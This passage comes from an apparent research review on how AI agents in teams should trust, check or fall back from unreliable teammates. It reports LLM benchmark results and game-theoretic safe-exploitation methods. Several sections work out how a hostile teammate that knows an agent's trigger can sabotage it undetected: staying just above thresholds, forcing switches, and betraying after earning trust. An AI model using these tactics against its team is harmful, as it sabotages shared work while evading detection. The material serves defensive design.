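where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance still to go at the end.

Davidson and colleagues compared three conditions: one model with the full map, one model with both half-maps, and two copies of a model with one half-map each. About two thirds of the models did roughly as well with both half-maps as with the full map, but almost all of them did worse as a pair. The drop was especially large for distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones.

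Many of the problems came from agents failing to agree on how to describe the maze. In one pair, the first agent gave positions as row then column and the second read them as column then row. Scores also depended on who spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 together when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did, partly because o3 tended to copy the weaker model's style.

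The model that worked alone had both halves of the map, so these results do not show that a paired agent should fall back. An agent that stopped relying on its partner would have only one half and could not move without the partner's agreement, so it would stay at the start and score zero.

They do suggest a partial fallback for tasks with looser rules. The agent could ask for its partner's map once and then plan the route alone, which would avoid most of the confusion over individual moves. This would work with a clumsy partner but not a dishonest one, because the two half-maps barely overlap and the agent could check very little of what its partner told it.

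In *Beyond Perfect Teammates*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 tasks that the main agent can't complete without its teammates. In one, the agent must decide whether any of three candidates qualifies to run a mine and, if one does, calculate that person's relocation package. The teammates hold separate records on certificates, experience, background checks and pay. A program verified that the answer could not be determined if any necessary teammate's records were missing.

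Each task has four versions. In the first, every colleague is reliable. In the others, one colleague makes a mistake when the agent first asks:

- It answers about the wrong context, such as reporting a failed background check from April when the job requires the one from March.
- It gives an incomplete answer, such as "between 5 and 30 years" of experience when the job requires at least 12.
- It does not reply.

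The table shows the percentage of tasks that four of the thirteen models solved.

| Main agent | All reliable | Wrong context | Incomplete | No reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7 | 90.7 | 95.7 | 95.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7 | 45.8 | 77.0 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.3 | 74.1 | 88.5 | 99.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.6 | 14.5 | 73.8 | 89.3 |

The successful agents asked the faulty colleague again, more precisely, rather than withdrawing from it. In tasks where a colleague gave a wrong-context answer, Claude Opus 5 followed up 90.8% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 46.6%. In a separate test with six other models, Huang et al. told the agent which reply was wrong and what to ask for instead. Four of the six then scored nearly as well as they had with reliable colleagues, so their main weakness had been noticing the problem or choosing how to fix it.

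Asking again works because these colleagues are careless but honest, and they give the right record when the agent asks for the right context. A hostile colleague could repeat the false figure, leaving the agent with no fallback that leads to the answer, like a robot that needs a partner to lift a heavy item. Withdrawing would then help a saboteur who wanted the team to fail.

### Relying less on a peer with a bad record

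When several peers offer answers, an agent can discount one of them without giving up the others. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) describes a team whose members each have a credibility score. After each task, the system estimates how much each member contributed and divides the team's reward in proportion, which raises or lowers the scores. A coordinator receives the scores when it writes the final answer. The system can be added to existing teams because it does not depend on the members' roles or on which members communicate with each other.

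Another option is to screen the messages between agents. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) presents a trust management system that flags malicious ones. The system detected more than 70% of them under every type of attack tested, even with three malicious agents in the team. As with a platoon's attack detector, a designer would also need to know how often such a system flags honest messages.

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, studied whether models use their peers' records. They trained small models to answer questions after seeing five earlier rounds and the current answers of two peers. One peer had always been right and the other always wrong. The researchers then swapped the peers' behaviour, so that the one with the good record gave the wrong answer. One trained model, Qwen 2.5-3B, fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% accuracy on mathematics questions. It had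 mostly learned to judge the current answers and paid little attention to who gave them.

When both peers were wrong, the model's accuracy fell to 48.7%. A copy trained to answer without peers reached 64.9%, so the model would have done better by keeping its own answer.

In Zhou and colleagues' two-stage remedy, the model first reads only the earlier rounds and writes a profile of each peer, then answers the current question using the profiles instead of the full history. Without further training, this raised Qwen 2.5-3B's score from 56.7% to 67.6% on the mathematics questions and from 66.2% to 74.3% on a programming test. In the version with an extra reward for judging peers, the first stage must end by naming the most reliable peer. This does not help when neither peer deserves trust. A belief that only compares stored types with one another has the same weakness.

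### The cost of caution with an honest peer

Most of these experiments put a faulty or hostile member in the team and measure the damage. They show much less about what an agent loses by distrusting a good teammate, but some of the scores allow a rough estimate. The table uses the scores of Qwen 2.5-3B after training. The model does better alone when the probability that both peers are wrong is above the value in the last column.

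| Test | Alone | One peer right | Both peers wrong | Work alone above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 64.9 | 86.5 | 48.7 | 57% |
| Programming | 63.5 | 86.5 | 32.4 | 43% |

Falling back on its own answer unnecessarily loses the model 22 to 23 points here, and relying on its peers when it shouldn't loses 16 to 31. The model should therefore keep consulting its peers until it thinks there is about a 50% chance that both are wrong. This estimate assumes that the designer has kept the copy of the model trained to work alone, since a model trained with peers might do worse without them.

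Huang and colleagues tested a milder form of caution by adding one sentence to the agent's instructions, "Some role agents may be unreliable." With reliable teammates, this lowered the accuracy of four models by 0.1 to 1.6 points. This loss is small, but the warning hardly changed what the models did. When a teammate answered about the wrong context, the warning changed accuracy by between −1.8 and +2.2 points. A warning that made agents check more would probably lower accuracy more when teammates are reliable.

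Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, measured most directly what models lose by being cautious. They wrote 324 scenarios in which a model makes three decisions in a row about an imperfect partner, such as whether to rely on its work, check the work, help the partner or take over. The rules give the partner's chance of success and the price of every action, so they could calculate the best choice at each stage. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios. The other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%.

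In 74 of the scenarios, the model could first pay to test one of two partners. The test was not worth its price in 32 of them, but Claude Sonnet 5 bought it in 29 of those and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Across all seven models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary tests could not have improved a later decision, whatever the result.

A single unnecessary test usually added little to the total cost. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced later losses by 0.046, raising the expected total cost from 10.009 to 10.262, or about 2.5%. The prices are invented, so the share of unnecessary tests is more informative than the amounts.

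Caution can also leave an agent with less information. In another scenario, two advisers each recommend a route. Reserving both routes has an expected cost of 1.837 in the first round, slightly less than the 1.860 for relying on one adviser. But an agent that reserves both learns only whether at least one route worked, while an agent that relies on one adviser learns whether that adviser was right. Over all three rounds, the cost is 9.282 for reserving both and 8.681 for relying on one.

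Across the fifteen scenarios with this structure, Claude Haiku 4.5 took the option that was better in the short term every time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 14, while GPT-5.6 Sol always chose the better long-term option. Models that took the short-term option suffered the same loss as an agent in the joint-or-solo game that works alone and can no longer see whether its teammate turns up. In seven matched pairs of scenarios, Sonnet 5 bought information every time it was offered as an explicit audit, but never chose the informative way of dividing the work.

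In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) found that excessive checking also causes failures. Chen measured trust by how much less an agent paid to check a teammate than the same model did without memory of earlier rounds. The more capable models cut their checks on a proven teammate by roughly 60% to 85%, while smaller ones changed little or not at all. After a failure, trust returned more slowly than it had formed, and failures close together reduced it more than the same number spread out. Agents that kept checking everything spent more, hesitated longer and failed more often through indecision than through misplaced trust.

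Better information about the partner did not reliably correct these habits. Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities implied by Bayes' rule in 24 of their scenarios. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six earlier mistakes but made three new ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of eight but made five new ones. When the payoffs are known, a designer may do better to have the model gather the evidence and an ordinary program calculate whether the agent should fall back.

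## How a hostile teammate can exploit the switch

So far the hostile teammate in the joint-or-solo game has missed rounds at random. A teammate that knows the agent's rule for falling back can do more damage by choosing which rounds to miss. It may have learned the rule by reading the agent's code or by watching when the agent falls back.

In this section the solo task yields 7 instead of 4, and the joint task still yields 10 or nothing. The joint task is the better choice when its expected reward, 2 + 7b, is above 7. This requires the agent's belief b that the teammate is reliable to be above 5/7, or odds of 2.5 to 1. The agent starts with odds of 9 to 1, applies Bayes' rule to the whole history, and sees whether the teammate turns up even when the agent works alone.

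### Staying just above the trigger

Suppose the teammate follows the pattern in the table. Each appearance multiplies the odds by 4.5 and each absence divides them by 8.

| Round | Teammate | Odds on "reliable" afterwards | Agent's average reward so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Turns up | 40.5 | 10.0 |
| 2 | Stays away | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| 3 | Turns up | 22.8 | 6.7 |
| 4 | Stays away | 2.8 | 5.0 |
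| 5 | Turns up | 12.8 | 6.0 |
| 6 | Turns up | 57.7 | 6.7 |
| 7 | Stays away | 7.2 | 5.7 |
| 8 | Turns up | 32.4 | 6.3 |
| 9 | Stays away | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 10 | Turns up | 18.2 | 6.0 |
| 11 | Turns up | 82.1 | 6.4 |
| 12 | Stays away | 10.3 | 5.8 |

The odds never fall below 2.5, so the agent picks the joint task every time. It earns 70 points in 12 rounds, compared with 84 if it had worked alone and an expected 108 with a reliable teammate. It also ends up slightly more confident in the teammate than it was at the start.

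The teammate can keep this up indefinitely by turning up only about 58% of the time, because seven appearances slightly more than make up for five absences. The agent then averages 5.8 points a round, 1.2 less than it would earn alone. The attack works only if the agent could earn more than 5.8 points a round alone. If working alone earned it 4, a teammate who came 58% of the time would be worth keeping.

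Comparing the two types misses the problem because 58% attendance is about equally far from both. Testing each type separately would work better, because the agent would reject both. A reliable teammate has only a 0.4% chance of missing five or more of 12 rounds, and the hostile type has about the same chance of attending seven or more. But rejecting both types isn't enough for the agent to decide whether to leave. If the solo task had a reward of 4, the attendance record would be the same and the agent should stay.

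The return check does use the payoffs. With a margin of 0.5, it triggers when the average reward is below 6.5. The average after 12 rounds is 5.8, which is low enough to trigger it. A teammate who knows about the check can turn up 65% of the time, which keeps the average at 6.5 and avoids triggering it. The agent then loses 0.5 points a round instead of 1.2.

A smaller margin would reduce that loss but cause more false fallbacks. For example, an honest teammate who turns up 75% of the time is worth 7.5 points a round. After 20 rounds, the check would wrongly reject this teammate 10% of the time with a margin of 0.5 and 21% of the time with no margin.

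Another defence is to hide the trigger by making it random. For example, the agent could draw a new threshold before every round, somewhere between odds of 2.5 and 9. A teammate following the pattern in the table would then avoid a fallback through all 12 rounds less than once in 200 attempts. But the teammate can defeat this by appearing one extra time at the start, which multiplies all the later odds by 4.5 and keeps them above 9. It can then go back to missing 42% of rounds. The random trigger also hurts honest teammates, since one who came to the first round and missed the second would now lose the agent's cooperation 61% of the time.

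Any yes-or-no trigger can miss small, scattered deviations. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) studies an agent that plays a safe strategy in small poker-like games and departs from it to exploit an opponent's mistakes. The paper compares this method with a gate that waits for enough evidence and then commits fully to exploiting the opponent. Twelve of the test opponents made slight errors across many decisions instead of one obvious mistake, and in the main test the gate acted on none of them.

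Their own method sorts the opponent's decisions into 12 kinds of situation and keeps a confidence interval for how often the opponent takes each action. It flags an action only when the whole interval lies more than 0.10 away from how often a sound player would take it. The intervals remain valid however often the agent checks them, so the chance of wrongly flagging any action during a match is at most 5%, a limit that repeated use of an ordinary test does not provide.

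This protection makes detection slower. In a larger version of the poker game, short matches often ended before the method had confirmed anything. An opponent can also deviate by less than 0.10 forever, undetected.

### Forcing repeated switches

The teammate does more harm if it stays away only when the agent is counting on it. It can predict those rounds by doing the same calculation as the agent. In round 1 the odds are 9, so the agent picks the joint task and the teammate stays away. The odds drop to 1.1, so the agent works alone. The teammate then turns up, which raises the odds to 5.1. The agent returns to the joint task, and the teammate stays away again.

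After 12 rounds the teammate has turned up for seven and missed five, as in the table, and the agent's odds are again 10.3. But the agent has earned only 49 points, because the teammate turned up only when the agent was working alone. In the long run the agent wastes 42% of its rounds and averages about 4.1 points per round.

The agent also changes task nine times in those 12 rounds, which would be a further loss if each change took time or fuel. A common way to stop an agent from going back and forth is to set separate thresholds for leaving and returning, as Mehmood and colleagues did for their robots. If the agent still leaves below odds of 2.5 but returns only at 20, the same kind of attack makes it change task five times instead of nine, but it still earns 49 points. The teammate must turn up more often before the agent returns, but the agent then tolerates more absences before it leaves.

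A minimum stay in each mode has the same weakness when used alone. If the agent had to work alone for ten rounds after each fallback, a teammate who appeared in all ten would raise the odds that it is reliable so far that the agent would tolerate seven absences before falling back again. This happens because Bayes' rule counts those appearances in full, even though they did not help the agent.

The agent therefore also has to limit the credit. One way is to work alone for a fixed number of rounds after each fallback, restart with odds of 9, and never let the odds rise above 9. Any absence by the teammate from the joint task then triggers a fallback. The table gives the agent's average reward per round with a teammate who misses every joint round and with the reliable type.

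| Rounds alone after each fallback | Teammate who misses every joint round | Reliable teammate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5.8 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 7.7 |

Longer stays in the fallback bring the agent's score against a hostile teammate closer to the 7 points it could guarantee alone. They also make it lose more of the 9 points it would get with a reliable teammate, who accidentally misses one round in ten and triggers a fallback each time.

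A minimum stay in the cooperative mode would make switches even rarer, but it would commit the agent to the joint task for that time, and the teammate could miss every round. If a single absence does a lot of harm, only the fallback mode should have a minimum stay.

### Evidence that predictable switchers lose

In the joint-or-solo game, the teammate can compute the agent's odds directly. In more complicated games, experiments have shown that a learning program can anticipate an agent that switches policies. *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) introduced an algorithm, Bayes-ToMoP, to do this. Its targets include agents that use Bayesian Policy Reuse, which choose from a policy library according to their belief about the other player. "ToM" stands for theory of mind, which is reasoning about what someone else believes.

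The program keeps two beliefs. One is the usual belief about which strategy the opponent is using. The other is an estimate of what the opponent believes about the program's own policy. In each game it does the following:

1. It uses the second belief to work out which policy a policy-reuse agent would choose next.
2. It combines that prediction with the first belief. A confidence weight between 0 and 1 determines how much the prediction counts.
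3. It plays the policy from its own library that does best against the combination.
4. It updates both beliefs from the rewards. Because one player's gain is the other's loss, its own reward also gives it the opponent's.
5. It raises the confidence weight if its recent win rate is improving and lowers it if the win rate is slipping. If the win rate falls below a threshold, it changes whether it uses the prediction at all.

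Yang and colleagues tested it on rock-paper-scissors and two games played on a 7 × 7 grid. In soccer, a player scores by carrying the ball into the opponent's goal, and the ball changes hands when both players move onto the same square. In thieves and hunters, the hunter scores by reaching a goal square at the same moment as the thief and loses a point if the thief gets there uncaught.

The program faced three kinds of opponent: a policy-reuse agent, one that changed at random between fixed strategies, and one that alternated between fixed strategies and policy reuse. The table gives the percentage of soccer games each method won.

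| Method | Against policy reuse | Against changing fixed strategies | Against the alternating opponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy reuse | 49.8 | 99.4 | 66.3 |
| DRON, a network that combines several learned responses | 74.8 | 76.5 | 75.4 |
| Deep BPR+, policy reuse with neural networks | 71.6 | 99.5 | 78.9 |
| Bayes-ToMoP | 99.8 | 98.2 | 98.5 |

Two policy-reuse agents played each other about evenly, but an agent that added one level of reasoning about its opponent's beliefs won almost every game against a policy-reuse agent. The policy-reuse agent was very good at recognising fixed strategies, but this did not protect it against an opponent that could predict its next choice.

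The test favoured the predictor, which had access to the opponent's library and to data on how each policy in it performed against the predictor's own policies. The opponents also chose only from that library. A saboteur without that information would probably do less well. The result is still a reason to assume that a hostile teammate could exploit any switching rule it can copy or study.

An agent could defend itself by also reasoning one level deeper. Two copies of Bayes-ToMoP do not gain an advantage over each other, so this would remove the predictor's advantage. The deeper reasoning reduced performance against simple opponents by only about one percentage point in soccer, because Bayes-ToMoP took longer to conclude that it was not facing a policy-reuse agent. But a teammate may reason even more deeply, as the senders who planned around the ℵ-IPOMDP detector did.

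Yang and colleagues also gave the program a way to detect an opponent whose strategy isn't in its library. If the program's win rate over a fixed number of recent games falls below a threshold, it learns a new response. This let it recover when an opponent switched to an unfamiliar strategy at game 200. Yang and colleagues assumed that the opponent won't change strategy again during learning, and a hostile teammate who knew that would wait until learning ended before changing again.

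### Provoking a needless fallback

A saboteur may want the agent to fall back. With odds of 9 and a solo task worth 7, a single absence in the first round is enough to trigger the switch. If the fallback is permanent, the agent won't switch back even if the teammate turns up for the other 99 rounds of a 100-round game. The agent earns 693 points in those rounds, almost 300 fewer than the 990 it would have earned by staying. An honest teammate would also miss the first round one time in ten.

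The return check does not help here, because working alone earns exactly the security value, as yielding to a bully did in Chicken.

Letting the agent return to the joint task removes most of the loss. If it sees the teammate turn up in the second round, its odds in the teammate's favour rise to 5.1 and it returns in the third. But a teammate can exploit this rule by forcing repeated switches. Requiring a minimum stay after each switch defends against that, though it gives a saboteur another way to provoke fallbacks with little effort.

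If the agent stays on the fallback policy for ten rounds after each switch, a teammate who misses only the rounds in which the agent picks the joint task is absent once in every 11 rounds. Its attendance is 91%, slightly better than the reliable type's, so a check of attendance alone would find nothing wrong. But the agent averages only 6.4 points with this teammate, compared with 8.0 with an honest one who attends 90% of the time.

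The agent can catch this by recording the rounds in which it relied on the teammate separately from the rest. A reliable teammate would miss three relied-on rounds in a row only once in a thousand times. But the agent relies on the teammate only once per cycle, so the third absence doesn't come until round 23. An agent that decided after two absences would misjudge 1% of reliable teammates at that point, and more as the partnership went on.

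Another remedy is to make the fallback less damaging, so that a hostile teammate gains less by provoking it. Lyons and colleagues' short-gap sensor controller and the guarded joint task both do this, but they reduce what the agent can earn in normal operation or need favourable conditions.

*Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) presents an algorithm that searches for the best response to several classes of opponent. When it finds evidence of exploitation, it switches to a policy that enforces a fair outcome, so that the opponent has no incentive to exploit it. The threat of this switch works on a self-interested teammate but, like the threat to withdraw cooperation, does not deter a saboteur.

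### Earning trust before one costly betrayal

The losses so far have built up over many rounds, which gives the agent time to react. A single betrayal can also cause a large loss. Suppose in round 21 the agent can choose a big job instead of working alone. It gains 100 if the teammate turns up and loses 600 if the teammate does not.

With a reliable teammate, the big job is worth 30 points on average, compared with 7 for working alone. At the agent's starting belief of 0.9 that the teammate is reliable, the job would be worth −19, so the agent would refuse it. A single appearance by the teammate raises that belief enough for the agent to accept. A saboteur can therefore turn up for 20 ordinary rounds, which gains the agent 60 points over working alone, and then stay away from the big job. The agent finishes with −400 points instead of the 147 it would have earned alone.

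A faster detector would not prevent this, because the loss itself is the first sign of hostility. Forgetting old rounds would not prevent it either, because the recent rounds look just as good as the old ones.

An opponent can play a certain way for a while so that the agent learns to exploit it, and then exploit what the agent has learned. Poker researchers call this the get-taught-and-exploited problem. *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2011) takes the name from a 2007 article by Sandholm.

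Their poker program, DBBR, shows why a good record can mislead even when the opponent isn't trying to deceive. It played a safe strategy for the first 1,000 hands of a match while collecting statistics on its opponent. It then played a best response to its model of the opponent, which it updated every 50 hands. They chose the long opening to gather enough data and the 50-hand interval to stay within a time limit, but both also set a minimum time before the program could change strategy.

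DBBR won more than the safe strategy against all seven opponents, four of which followed trivial rules such as "always raise". But against two of them its win rate fell for several hundred hands after it switched from the safe strategy. The safe strategy had rarely entered certain long sequences of raises, so the program had almost no data on them. In one hand against the opponent that always raised, it raised with very weak cards because it assumed the opponent would fold, as a sound player would have. Similarly, a teammate's attendance in ordinary rounds is weak evidence of what it will do when a big job comes along.

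### Risking only what the opponent has given away

In 2011, Ganzfried and Sandholm rejected the natural safeguard of gambling only with past winnings. Suppose an agent has won $50 in the first 50 rounds of a game that is fair to both sides, and then risks up to $1 in each of the remaining 50. The opponent may have been playing perfectly and the agent may just have been lucky, in which case the added risk could bring the agent's expected total below zero, the value of the game. They concluded that no agent could deviate from safe play to exploit an opponent and still guarantee that value, which is the agent's security value.

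In *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015), Ganzfried and Sandholm disproved their own earlier claim. Jeary and Turrini (2023) explain in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* that an agent can tell an opponent's mistake from luck when the opponent does something that would lose on average against a safe strategy. Ganzfried and Sandholm call this a gift. The agent keeps a running total of gifts and may risk no more than that total.

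In rock-paper-scissors, the safe strategy of playing at random breaks even against every opponent. An opponent who always plays rock therefore gives the agent no gifts, and the agent cannot safely exploit it. If the game had a fourth option that always lost a point, an opponent who picked it would give the agent a point that no sound player would lose. The agent could then risk that point by playing paper once and still do at least as well as safe play guarantees.

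For each round, the version that Jeary and Turrini describe works as follows:

1. The agent finds the best response to its current model of the opponent.
2. It calculates how far below the guaranteed value this response could fall against the worst opponent.
3. If that shortfall is no larger than the balance of gifts, it plays the best response. Otherwise it plays the safe strategy.
4. After the round it adds to the balance what its strategy should have earned on average against the observed play, minus the guaranteed value. For situations that did not come up, it assumes that the opponent would have played as well as possible.

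The last step removes luck from the calculation, so neither a run of good cards nor a lucky random choice by the agent increases the balance.

In the joint-or-solo game, the strict version of the rule would never let the agent cooperate. The solo task earns the agent 7 points whatever the teammate does, so the teammate can't add to the balance while the agent works alone, and it stays at zero. The agent needs a balance of 7 to try the joint task, because if the teammate is absent it earns 7 points less than it would alone. To make cooperation possible, the designer has to give the agent a starting allowance, say 14 points. The balance then rises by 3 each time the teammate appears at the joint task and falls by 7 each time the teammate is absent.

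Against the pattern in the first table, the agent's balance goes to 17, 10, 13 and then 6, and it stops cooperating after four rounds. It ends the 12 rounds with 76 points, 8 fewer than working alone from the start and 6 more than the agent that kept trusting. Its total can never fall more than 14 points behind working alone, whatever the teammate does and however long the game lasts. It would also refuse the big job in round 21, because its balance after 20 appearances would be 74 and the job could leave it 607 points behind.

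This protection loses points when the teammate is reliable. Such a teammate would use up the allowance by accident about 7% of the time, after which the agent would work alone permanently and give up 2 points a round. The agent would also need about 300 rounds with the teammate before accepting the big job, and it would give up 23 points on average each time it refused.

*Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) proves that some such loss is unavoidable in matching pennies, where the agent wins a point if its coin matches the other player's and loses one if not. An agent that ignores its belief and tosses its coin averages zero, one point short of the best possible result whether the belief is right or wrong. An agent that follows its belief completely gets the best result when the belief is right but falls two points short when it is wrong. For every strategy in between,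 the two shortfalls also add up to two points, so reducing one raises the other by the same amount. The paper extends this trade-off to other one-shot games.

Li and Huang's method limits the possible loss per round instead of the total. The agent computes a response as if the opponent followed the agent's model with some probability p and otherwise played as it liked. Before using the response, the agent calculates the most that any opponent could win against that response. If this exceeds a set budget, the agent discards the response and tries a lower p. The calculation does not use the model, so a deceived agent may choose an unprofitable response but never one that could lose more than the budget.

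In tests on Leduc hold'em, a small form of poker, Li and Huang's method gained 6.2 times as much as the yes-or-no gate against 24 scripted opponents. A comparison method used the same estimates of the opponent but played the full best response some of the time. Its strategy could lose up to 2.04 chips a hand to an ideal opponent, compared with 0.15 for Li and Huang's. Their limit on losses is weaker than Ganzfried and Sandholm's in long games, because an opponent can win the budgeted amount in every hand.

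### What carries over to teams

The strongest of these guarantees are for two-player zero-sum games. Ganzfried and Sandholm's proofs cover those games, and so does Li and Huang's, which also requires the game to be small enough to compute every possible reply. Yang and colleagues tested Bayes-ToMoP only in two-player competitive games and left larger groups to future work.

Worst-case planning is more reasonable in a two-player zero-sum game than in a team, because the game has two properties that most teams lack. An opponent who plays for its own reward is also trying to minimise the agent's, so the worst case is a realistic forecast. The security value is also what both players get from sound play, so an agent that plays to guarantee it loses nothing against a strong opponent.

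The accounting works in games that are not zero-sum, provided that the fallback has a known minimum payoff and there is a limit on how much each cooperative action could lose. Jeary and Turrini come close to this. Because large games rarely have a known perfect strategy, they replace the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of the agent's starting strategy. They suggest that the same change would allow safe exploitation with more than two players. In the joint-or-solo game, the starting strategy is to work alone.

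A poker opponent makes a gift by mistake, whereas a reliable teammate adds to the balance by doing its job. A saboteur can also add to the balance, but only by contributing real work, and it can later take back at most what it contributed plus the starting allowance.

With several teammates, the agent would ideally keep a separate balance for each one, because a saboteur could use up a shared balance that honest teammates had built up. Separate balances require the agent to know who caused each gain and loss, which is often unclear in joint work. The worst case also includes several hostile teammates acting together, so the agent may need a much larger allowance before it can cooperate at all.

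Some methods do address games in which the players' interests partly coincide. For two-player games, Damer and Gini's *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* lets an agent choose how far to act on a prediction, based on its confidence in the prediction and a safety margin set in advance. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) allows more players and a different degree of caution towards each. The agent assumes that each of the others follows its predicted behaviour with some probability, and otherwise treats that player as a possible threat. A team member could use this to trust a proven colleague while guarding against a new one.

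*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) relaxes the standard of safety. Even a careful agent has weaknesses in large games, so the paper requires only that adapting to an opponent not add to them. The same standard could suit an agent whose fallback has no proven minimum performance, such as a robot that has to keep using a shared workspace. It would keep a hostile teammate from luring the agent into a worse position, but would not fix weaknesses already in the original policy.

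Separate thresholds, minimum stays and random triggers can be used in any kind of game because they act only on the agent's own belief. They lack comparable guarantees, and the joint-or-solo calculations show that their effect depends heavily on the details. For example, a return threshold that looks strict changes nothing if the teammate can meet it by turning up when it isn't needed.
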